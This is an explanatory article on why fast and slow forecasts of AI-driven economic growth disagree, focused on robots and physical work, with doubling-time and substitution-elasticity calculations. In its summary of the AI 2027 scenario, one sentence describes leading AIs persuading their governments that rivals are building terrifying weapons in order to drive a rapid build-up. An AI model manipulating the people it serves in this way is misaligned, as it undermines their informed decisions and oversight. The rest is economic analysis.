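# Why AI's effect on non-computer work is a central disagreement between fast and slow forecasts of AI-driven change

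## What is the disagreement about?

Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much artificial intelligence will speed up economic growth. Interviewing the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Rob Wiblin put the low end of informed opinion at an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year when AI's effect is at its peak. That would raise growth in rich economies from about 2% a year to 2.3%. At the high end he put people who expect the economy to grow by 1,000% a year or more. The high figure is roughly three thousand times the low one, but the comparison is imprecise, and Wiblin himself described the gap as a hundred-, thousand- or ten-thousandfold.

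Published forecasts are somewhat closer together. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 30 extra points a year over the coming decade. Some of the best-known estimates are near the bottom of that range. For example, Cunningham's table in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists Goldman Sachs at 1.5 extra points.

In fast forecasts, AI multiplies economic or physical growth within years or a few decades, while in slow forecasts growth stays near its historical rate for decades. People on both sides can agree that AI will soon do most computer work and still disagree about what happens to building, repairing, mining, nursing and running experiments. The disagreement also affects which policies people favor. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who want to speed up AI tend to think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years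 to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. People who fear AI tend to expect an upheaval within five years, or within a week, and would like to stretch that to ten years.

### Computer work and non-computer work

Computer work means tasks that a person can do entirely with a computer and an internet connection, such as writing software, preparing a tax return, translating a manual or designing a bridge. Many sources call it remote work. Non-computer work requires a person or machine to be physically present, as in welding a bridge, clearing a drain or turning a patient over in bed.

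Most jobs mix computer work with other work. A nurse writes up notes on a screen and then puts in a drip. An electrician prices jobs by email, and a chemist plans an experiment at a desk before pipetting at a bench. Official statistics mostly count people by occupation, so they don't show how much of each job is done on a computer. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, divides American workers into "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else, and puts 62.4% in the cognitive group. But that group includes nurses, dentists and schoolteachers, who spend much of the day working with people in person. The 62.4% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much work an AI could do through a computer, and is probably too high.

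Non-computer work covers two kinds of activity. One is making and moving things, in factories, mines, farms, building sites and freight. The other is serving people in person, as nurses, childminders, waiters and hairdressers do. A shortage of hairdressers would hardly affect how fast a country could multiply its steel, power stations or robots, but it would matter a good deal for gross domestic product (GDP). Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) that world output counts haircuts, doctors' appointments and teaching alongside food and clothes, each weighted by its value.

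A made-up economy shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose people spend half their money on goods and half on in-person services, and that in one year the output of goods doubles while services grow by 2%. GDP growth is roughly the average of the two growth rates, weighted by spending, so it comes to 51%. If goods were so cheap that people spent only a tenth of their money on them, the same growth rates would give GDP growth of about 12%. Economists call this shift of spending towards slow-improving sectors Baumol's cost disease. AI Frontiers applies the idea to education and to health care, which is about 18% of American GDP. It argues that if AI speeds up manufacturing but barely affects those two sectors, GDP growth will stay modest. So two people who agree about robots could publish very different GDP forecasts.

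### Growth rates and doubling times

Yearly growth rates are hard to compare by eye because growth compounds. The doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, is easier to picture. It equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where *g* is the yearly growth rate as a decimal.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
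| 2.3% | 30 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 1,000% | 3.5 months | 26 billion |

The top two rows compare no effect at all with the low-end forecast. They differ by only 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, which after a decade leaves the economy about 3% bigger than it would have been. The bottom row shows why anyone who mentions 1,000% growth means a brief peak.

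In this literature, explosive growth means growth of about 30% a year, ten times the recent world rate of 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also require world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster does not count. Davidson illustrates the rate with past technologies. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. Getting from the first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years.

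People in the debate are often careless with these units. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, who advised planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and interprets this as growth of 100% a year. But two doublings in a decade require only about 15% a year. AI Frontiers understates the gap between a forecast of 0.71% extra productivity over ten years and a scenario of 18% annual growth, calling it 25-fold. On a yearly basis, the gap is more than 200-fold.

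### Capability, diffusion and effect

A forecast of AI-driven growth has to answer several questions, and people who seem to agree have often answered different ones. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel of roughly ten people, many of them investors and technologists. The moderator asked whether AI that can do "everything humans can do" would more likely than not exist by 2030, and seven or eight raised their hands. He later asked whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years, and eight of the ten said it would. When Cotra pressed some of them on how both could be true, they switched to a much weaker definition of such AI, close to the chatbots already on sale.

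Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* identifies two disagreements behind the forecasts, one about how capable AI will become and one about how quickly it will spread through the economy. Growth forecasts also depend on how much using AI raises output, since an AI tool that a whole profession has adopted may still save each user only a few minutes.

Korinek and colleagues separately estimate the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks on which people use it (its diffusion), and the productivity gain each time they do. Multiplying the three gives the rise in overall productivity. In their modest scenario for 2030 the numbers are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.30, with the gain measured in logarithms, and the product is 0.012. In their extreme scenario they are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.80, and the product is 0.24. Each number differs by at most a factor of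 three between the scenarios, but the products differ by a factor of twenty. The effect on GDP also differs by a factor of twenty, with GDP 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one.

The same paper caps the share of tasks AI can ever affect at 62.4%, which is its entire cognitive group, and leaves out advances in robotics. It gives that omission as its main reason for stopping at 2030. Past that date, a forecaster has to account for non-computer work, and the same questions come up again. For example, an AI might wire a house with a robot body, or by guiding an untrained person step by step, or not at all. If it can, somebody still has to build the robots, sell them to contractors and satisfy the building inspector. And if wiring then becomes nearly free, the number of new houses may hardly change, because the real limits were land, planning permission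 and the supply of bricklayers.

### Two readings of economic history

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Cotra why people who have heard one another's arguments for years do not end up somewhere in the middle. She answered that each camp relies on a simple historical pattern and returns to it whenever a particular argument is inconclusive. She said she favours the fast side.

The slow camp expects AI to follow the pattern of the last century and a half. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the computer and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Charles Jones, who observes that apparently none of these changed the long-run rate. Computing power on an ordinary desk has risen about 100-million-fold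 since the early 1970s, and growth did not speed up. On this reading, growth would have fallen below 2% without a steady supply of new technologies, and AI is the next one.

The slow camp can also point out that the case for acceleration has looked good before. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s who sees education spreading, computers helping to design better computers and the internet on its way, and who predicts that growth is about to double. American growth slumped instead. But Jones himself accepts that growth could rise above 2%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects bottlenecks to slow the acceleration.

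The fast camp looks at about ten thousand years of economic history. In the estimates that Davidson uses in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), world economic growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second took about five hundred. Continuing the series gives 30% a year within decades. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a curve to the same kind of data, and the curve reaches infinite output around 2047. He considers that impossible and takes it as a sign that an economy that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable.

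A feedback loop explains the pattern. More people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming feed more people, who have more ideas in turn. The loop broke around 1880 because families in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Growth levelled off soon after, as Davidson says the theory would predict. If output could be used to create AI workers, as it was once used to support a larger population, the loop would start again.

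The long series is less reliable than its smooth curve suggests. Robin Hanson, an economist who used an early version, explains that its compiler, Brad De Long, built the ancient part from population estimates, assuming that consumption per person was roughly constant. That part of the curve is therefore mostly a guess about how many people were alive. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* calls the pre-modern data "mostly extremely unreliable" and argues that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well as steady acceleration. Roodman's own tests partly support this: growth in the nineteenth century was faster than his model predicts from earlier history, and growth since 1990 has been slower. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman granted that the data are bad and that growth may have come in bursts. But a history of bursts does not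 rule out another, and both camps accept that the last one, the Industrial Revolution, raised growth from well under 1% a year to about 2%.

Each camp also has an explanation for why the other goes wrong, which may be why talking has helped so little. To the slow camp, a step-by-step story in which AI designs robots and robots build more robots is the kind that has always left out the delays. Someone could have told a similar story about television. Cotra says this makes the details of such stories feel hardly worth discussing. People in the fast camp hear "there will be bottlenecks" as a reflex. When they look into a specific bottleneck, they conclude that it might pull growth down from 1,000%, but they see no reason for growth to fall as low as 2%, or even 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu make an academic version of this complaint, that many objections to explosive growth come without an estimate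 of the growth rate the obstacle would allow. The camps also disagree about models. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that a model calibrated on the past forty years cannot reflect what the last three to five have revealed about AI.

Davidson would trust the record of 2% growth for the near future, where the data are recent and good, and give the longer history more weight the further ahead one looks. That seems sensible, but the 2% record covers only machines that needed people to operate them. In Davidson's example, the first billion extra laptops make many workers more productive, but after ten billion, another billion add almost nothing because nobody is left to use them. An AI that could do anything a person can do with a laptop would remove that limit. It would still need people to mine copper, run chip factories and mend power lines, and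 while those people are scarce, the feedback loop remains incomplete. Cotra's own statement of the fast case requires AIs to replace "not just the cognitive, but the cognitive and the physical".

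## Who forecasts fast or slow change, and what does each assume about non-computer work?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known fast forecast, has AI transforming physical production about a year after it surpasses humans at cognitive work. It follows an imaginary AI company month by month. In the scenario, the company's AI writes code better than the best human programmers by March 2027. By December 2027 it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best human at every cognitive task. By the end of 2028, factories directed by AI are producing a million new robots a month.

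Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several of his co-authors now work as the AI Futures Project. The five authors published the scenario in April 2025 as their best guess, and later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year. Their medians, the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the five, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman programmer, as he recalled in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The five also thought that AI progress through 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story.

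### From superintelligence to a robot economy

The robot economy in *AI 2027* starts with human workers. In the darker of the story's two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side that the other is building terrifying new weapons. Both countries set up special economic zones, waive red tape and let AI plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and very high pay attracts people who have lost their jobs to AI. Through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, the AI guides them step by step in physical tasks such as building factories. This AI-directed human labour lets the build-up begin before there are good robots.

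The workers convert existing factories to make robots, much as car plants switched to aircraft and tanks in the Second World War. The robots are better and cheaper than today's because a superintelligence designed them. They help build more efficient factories, which make more robots, and most of the new capacity goes into building further capacity. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones would double in size in about a year without outside supplies. They grow faster because they can buy what they lack from everyone else. The robot economy doesn't need to find its own ore and power until it is as big as the human one, and by then its factories have made the mining machines and solar panels. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded and new ones open around the world.

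Over those few years, the economic growth rate rises roughly thirtyfold (about 1.5 orders of magnitude). Growth of 3% a year would become about 95%, which is consistent with an economy that doubles every year.

This scenario works only if designing a good, cheap robot is mainly a thinking problem, which a superintelligence can solve in months without years of field trials. Governments and workers also have to cooperate at wartime speed. The comparison with the 1940s supports the assumption about cooperation much better than the one about design, because wartime car makers switched to building aircraft that engineers had already designed and flown, whereas nobody has a working version of the scenario's robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues support their doubling time mostly with comparisons, such as that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year.

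### The revised dates are all for computer work

The team has since moved its dates several times, both earlier and later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than an earlier model had. Two months later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to 75%.

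The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. One milestone the team tracks is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

A bigger change came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. They all now think an AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive during 2027, and they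 give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development by much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but gives a little under a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027.

The November figures bear on when an AI could do an electrician's paperwork, but none of them is a forecast of when a robot could do the wiring. The team's model even leaves out any unusual speed-up in making chips, and team members correct for that by hand. In the August update, for example, Lifland expected a faster transition to superintelligence than the model predicted, mainly because he thought AI would start to automate hardware production and the wider economy. In his list of what people mean by "timelines", Mowshowitz also separates time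 until a capability from time until an effect in the physical world.

### Rapid growth without superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence designs the robots, so a reader who doubts that superintelligence is near might also dismiss the robot economy. That is harder to do with the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, in which the United States and China agree to hold superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. The team describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance of such a plan happening at 5% to 20% (Rodriguez and Kokotajlo, 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

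The growth figures still show what the team expects of AI that is no better than the best human experts. In the scenario, world output grows by about 85% in 2032–33, doubling every thirteen or fourteen months. Governments then use tradable limits on computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and large numbers of robots are putting up apartment buildings. According to a footnote, world GDP rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of roughly 70% a year, and would rise further without the limits that governments have negotiated on AI progress and robot production.

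In *AI 2040*, governments use a treaty to hold the growth of the physical economy below what mines, motors and the skill of robots would allow. This claim about non-computer work is in one way stronger than any in *AI 2027*, because people can accept it without believing in a superintelligent designer. But it has less support than the scenario's detail on treaties and verification might suggest. *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, by a reader who calls the plan excellent, says the team should have explained its forecasts of robot automation in more detail. The growth figures depend heavily on those forecasts, since an employment rate of 8% requires machines that can do most roofing, nursing and plumbing.

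### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, sets a more exact test for when AI can do without human labor. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems and its supporting machinery that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036.

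The definition covers a great deal of physical work. To keep running, the AIs would have to repair power lines, replace worn-out equipment and maintain the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Eventually they would run short of some material and have to invent a way round the shortage. Intelligence alone would not be enough, because if people still ran the power stations on the day they died, the AIs might have no robots in place to take over. Cotra counts this dependence on physical machines as an advantage of the definition, because she expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate as soon as they can, and thinks that anyone who disagrees has found an important point of dispute.

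In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (April 2026) divides the route to automation into stages. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce something in it unaided, however slowly. Farming hasn't, because although tractors and combine harvesters make farmers vastly more productive, the harvest would still be zero if nobody could do any farm work. A sector reaches *parity* when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people would, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a good chess computer and costs money.

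Cotra applies these tests to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the rest, which gives six milestones. AI research is nearly all computer work. AI production includes a lot of non-computer work because it covers chips, the plants that make them, the equipment in those plants, and power stations. In Planned Obsolescence, she thought AI research was already close to adequacy and would reach it in the next couple of years. She expected parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, which puts supremacy at about 2031.

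She says much less about production. By then, she argues, AIs could learn new skills from far less data than they need today, including how to operate robots and run a mine. The rest would be "a matter of rolling out AI to enough places" and making enough machines for it to control. Self-sufficient AI is roughly equivalent to adequacy in AI production, so her two posts together allow about five years, or somewhat less, between AI that no longer benefits from human researchers and AI that could survive without human workers such as electricians.

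That interval may now be longer than she implied, because the research milestones may come sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded in November from the same METR findings that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If that happened and self-sufficiency still took until the mid-2030s, most of the wait would be for robots, mines and chip factories.

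### Lee's reply

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks self-sufficient AI will take far longer to arrive. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%.

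Before the debate, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubted that it would have enough physical bodies. So he and Cotra have similar views on computer work. Nearly all of the 40-year gap between their forecasts comes from non-computer work, which makes them the clearest example of this disagreement between two forecasters.

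Lee's case starts with the small wheeled robots he saw delivering lunch on a university campus six years before the debate. He wrote then that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and needed no further breakthrough. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still rare in most places. Lee can't say exactly why, but guesses at some mixture of repairs, human help and thin profits. He expects humanoid robots to have a harder time. Today's robots have poor hands compared with people's, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is no use to an employer even if its software is perfect. Once somebody has a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to build between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots.

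*AI 2027* has a very different timetable. If factories made 12 million robots in one year and doubled their output every year after that, they would have made a total of 100 million by early in the fourth year. *AI 2027* includes many kinds of robots, some of which would be easier to make than a humanoid, but that explains only part of the difference.

Lee also expects specialised machines to leave some awkward tasks to people. A robot bolted to a factory floor may do 99% of a job and still need a person to bring it the parts. Someone also has to climb the telephone pole or be on hand at a particular mine in Chile. These tasks are spread all over the world, so a small group of people living in one place couldn't do them. Cotra wondered whether AI might soon need only thousands of people for its physical work. Lee thought the number would stay far higher, perhaps in the tens of millions, which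 is also Cotra's guess for the number needed today.

Lee also worries about know-how. If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Cotra answered that companies will have trained AI on much of that knowledge by then, because automating chip production would be so profitable. She also expects AIs to become good at working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She thinks superintelligent systems might even do without ordinary robots, by directing laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Neither has much evidence about this route, and it accounts for some of the gap between their dates.

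Lee's 50 years is a forecast for self-sufficiency, an extreme standard that Cotra herself calls a late milestone, and it does not imply slow growth. An economy in which machines did 99% of the physical work and people did the rest would not meet that standard, but it could be many times larger than today's. Lee expects something like this, with companies automating most of a job, hiring people for the rest and expanding the whole system. He also thinks AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He does not say how fast GDP would grow in the meantime.

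### Delays that do not depend on robots

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected its economic effects to unfold over decades. Much of their argument would hold even if all work were done on computers.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a technology from the products built on it, and both of these from its diffusion. The newsletter named after the essay applies this idea to programming in *What will be left for us to work on?*, which describes four stages. First, models improve. Second, companies turn them into products, such as coding agents. Third, early users find that letting an AI write code unsupervised is a poor way to make serious software, and they develop more careful methods. Finally, the work is reorganised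 around the tool. Programming is done almost entirely on a computer, and it still has to go through all four stages. On this view, a robot that wired houses as well as an electrician would be near the beginning of a long process on the day it went on sale.

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined several of the *AI 2027* team in a statement of common ground. The two groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and went into use in the near future. In Rodriguez and Kokotajlo, Kokotajlo similarly expects that AI frozen at its 2026 level would change the world about as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that, but they disagree with him about whether something far more capable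 will follow soon, and whether institutions would let it act quickly if it did.

By November 2026 they had accepted much of what fast forecasters say about capability. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they still expect the pace of change to depend more on how people and organisations change than on capability. This forecast is harder to test than Lee's or Cotra's, because "decades" covers a wide range of growth rates and good benchmark results provide little evidence about institutions either way.

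### When AI arrives and how fast the world then changes

Some forecasters expect powerful AI to arrive late but then change the economy quickly. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said they expected AI that could fully replace a remote worker around 2045 or later, much later than most people in the AI industry did. But once AI could do the work, they expected the economy to double every year or two. The robot economy in *AI 2027* grows that fast about two decades earlier.

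Erdil and Besiroglu both contributed to a growth model, released by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, that reflects their reasoning about physical work. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, growth during the period of automation runs at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3%, or between 6% and 60% a year. The model assumes that any task can eventually be automated, given enough computing power and new ideas. On that assumption, plumbing may be automated later than programming but will still be automated, so non-computer work can delay explosive growth but cannot prevent it. METR's findings count against the late date that Erdil and Besiroglu gave for computer work, but have no bearing on what they expect to happen afterwards.

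Lee holds nearly the opposite view. He can imagine AI with the necessary mental abilities within ten years, followed by decades in which machines still need people. Cotra suspects that many others hold some version of this view. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) observes that even people who worry little about AI often now expect AGI within five or ten years, and argues that they stay calm because they expect it to take a very long time to transform the real world.

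Cotra proposes a question to make this disagreement explicit. If AI in 2028 can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, would those fields make in each calendar year? Two people who agree about when AI arrives could still answer "two" and "a hundred". Cotra's own answer is towards the high end. She told Wiblin there was a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers.

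The question is useful because it fixes the arrival date and leaves only the speed open. It also makes non-computer work central, because it assumes the engineers' calculations are automated while people or machines must still build and test the batteries.

| Forecaster | AI and computer work | Change in the physical world | Assumption about non-computer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Superintelligence in December 2027; in November 2026 the team gave 35–65% for all white-collar work before 2028 | A million robots a month by the end of 2028, doubling in about a year | AI directs people at first, then robots build robots |
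| AI Futures Project, 2026 (a recommendation) | Top-expert level in the mid-2030s; superintelligence delayed to 2040 | 85% growth in 2032–33, then at most one doubling a year | Robots do most of it without superintelligence; a treaty limits the pace |
| Cotra, 2026 | AI research gains nothing from humans by about 2031 | Self-sufficient AI more likely than not by early 2036 | AI learns physical skills quickly; the rest is deployment and building machines |
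| Lee | Necessary cognitive abilities possible within ten years | Self-sufficient AI under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years | Robots stay costly to repair, and people do the last few per cent |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025–26 | Rapid improvement, no date | Decades | Organisations adapt slowly to any technology, with or without robots |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025 | Around 2045 or later | Economy doubles every year or two | Machines eventually do every task |

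## How much would the economy grow if AI automated only computer work?

Suppose AI takes over every task a person can do through a computer, at almost no cost, while robots stay as they are. Lee thinks something like this could last for decades, while Cotra's dates allow about five years of it. How much the economy would grow in that time depends on how much of today's work is computer work, and on how well extra computer work can make up for a shortage of other work. Researchers have counted computer work in several ways, but nobody has directly measured how well it can replace other work. Estimates of the economic gain range from about 50% to a hundredfold.

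### Counting computer work

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Dingel and Neiman estimated that 37% of US jobs can be done from home. They used survey answers from O*NET, a US government database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations, and excluded every occupation whose answers ruled out working from home. Working outdoors every day or relying heavily on driving vehicles or operating machinery was enough to exclude an occupation. The remaining jobs account for 46% of all wages because they pay better than average.

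Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound because they ignored many things that make working from home difficult but not impossible. Their method counts 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible in the spring of 2020, when schools were teaching online. Counting those teachers as unable to work from home lowers the total by about five percentage points. In 2018, before the pandemic, less than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day, and those who did typically spent well under half their working hours there.

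Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, counted tasks instead of jobs. O*NET lists the tasks that make up each occupation, and he had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o label each one according to whether a person could do it remotely. He then checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of tasks were labeled as doable remotely, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled that way, and only 18% had all of their top three.

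The 34% and the 37% are close only by coincidence. Dingel and Neiman's 37% is the share of jobs that people could do entirely from home, so the nearest equivalent in Barnett's data is the 13% or the 18%. Barnett attributes the gap to the purpose of each count. During a pandemic, it was useful to know whether a job could continue from home at all, even if the service got worse. Barnett wanted to know which tasks an AI with a computer might soon take over, so he had no reason to accept the lower standards of an emergency. His 13% is also a share of occupations rather than workers, so it may differ from the share of people with such jobs.

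Most jobs in Barnett's data also mix remote tasks with other work. The top five tasks are all remote in 13% of occupations. If remote tasks were scattered at random, that would be true of fewer than 1% (0.34⁵ is about 0.005), so computer work is concentrated in desk jobs. Still, an AI that did all of it would take over the core of about one occupation in eight, and part of the work in many others.

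In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu counted physical work instead. They found that 29.6% of American workers need to use their feet or legs on the job and that 34% don't use a keyboard. Manual occupations employ 44% of workers but account for only 30% of earnings. Subtracting the 29.6% from 100% would make about 70% of work non-physical, which is too high for the same reason as the 62.4% in cognitive occupations. Kording and Marinescu treat surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical.

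Data on AI use show roughly the same divide between computer work and other work. Kording and Marinescu cite 2025 studies of the AI assistants Claude (Anthropic) and Copilot (Microsoft) that found less use and less scope for use in transport, food preparation and healthcare support. *Remote Work and AI* (Gallacher, 2024), a preliminary paper, found that occupations with more potential for remote work are also more exposed to AI. Neither finding shows how much work AI could complete by itself.

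### A formula for two kinds of work

To turn a share of tasks into a growth estimate, Barnett uses a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution production function:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, R is the amount of computer work and N is the amount of non-computer work. A is the general level of technology, which multiplies everything else. If we set R, N and A to 1 today, output is also 1 and the weight α is computer work's share of today's income from work. Barnett sets α at 0.34, his estimate of computer work's share of tasks, which assumes that the average computer task is worth as much as the average non-computer task. The formula has no separate term for buildings, machines or land.

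The remaining symbol, ρ, determines how well one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If computer work becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, employers use about σ% more of it relative to other work. At σ = 0, more of one kind of work is useless without more of the other, while at very high values the two are nearly interchangeable.

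Barnett's low case has σ = 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. The formula then becomes

Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

As AI supplies more computer work, R grows and 0.34/R shrinks towards zero. If N stays at 1, output approaches 1/0.66, or about 1.5. The economy therefore grows by at most about 50%, however much computer work AI does.

Output can rise further if people change jobs. Barnett assumes that about half of the workers whom AI displaces move into non-computer work. Out of every 100 workers, 34 did computer work and 66 did non-computer work, so the number doing non-computer work grows from 66 to 83. That raises N by 26%, and output approaches 1.26/0.66, or about 1.9. This is the basis for his statement that GDP could double even on pessimistic assumptions. More than two-fifths of the gain comes from roughly one worker in six moving from computer work to jobs in places such as building sites,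 kitchens and hospital wards. If all the displaced workers moved, output would reach 2.3.

In Barnett's high case, σ is 10 and ρ is 0.9. A hundredfold rise in R makes the sum in the brackets about 22, and raising that to the power 1/0.9 gives output of about 31. Barnett says, more cautiously, that output would grow more than tenfold. Other values of σ give the results below, with α at 0.34 and nobody changing jobs.

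| σ | Output if R rises 100-fold | Output if R rises 1,000-fold | Output if R is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 42 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 10 | no limit |
| 4 | 26 | 241 | no limit |
| 10 | 31 | 303 | no limit |

The results change most when the elasticity of substitution between computer and non-computer work is between 0.6 and 4. Non-computer work limits the size of the economy only when the elasticity is below 1. At 0.9, that limit is so high that even a thousandfold rise in computer work leaves the economy far below it. Above 1, an economy could in principle run on computer work alone.

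Barnett illustrates the difference with two industries. Machines made food so cheap that farming is now only 1–2% of American GDP. They also made cloth much cheaper during the Industrial Revolution, but the British textile industry grew into a key part of the economy. In the low case, computer work shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did. Its share of income falls from 34% to about 0.5% by the time R has risen a hundredfold. In the high case, its share rises to 97%.

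These shares affect how much computer work anyone would pay to produce. Barnett estimates that ten billion digital workers would need the equivalent of about 250 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips running at full efficiency. He thinks the world could have that many in the early 2030s. In the low case, though, increasing R a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold adds less than half of one per cent to output, so few investors would want to fund the extra work.

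The share of the economy counted as computer work also matters, though usually less than σ. The next table keeps σ at 0.5 and changes only this share. The 60% figure is an estimate of cognitive work's share of the economy, from a 2023 forecast by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that Cunningham summarises.

| What counts as computer work | Share | Highest possible output (today = 1) |
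|---|---|---|
| Occupations whose top five tasks are all remote | 13% | 1.1 |
| Remote tasks | 34% | 1.5 |
| Wages in jobs that people could do from home | 46% | 1.9 |
| Cognitive work | 60% | 2.5 |
| Jobs that don't require the use of feet or legs | 70% | 3.4 |

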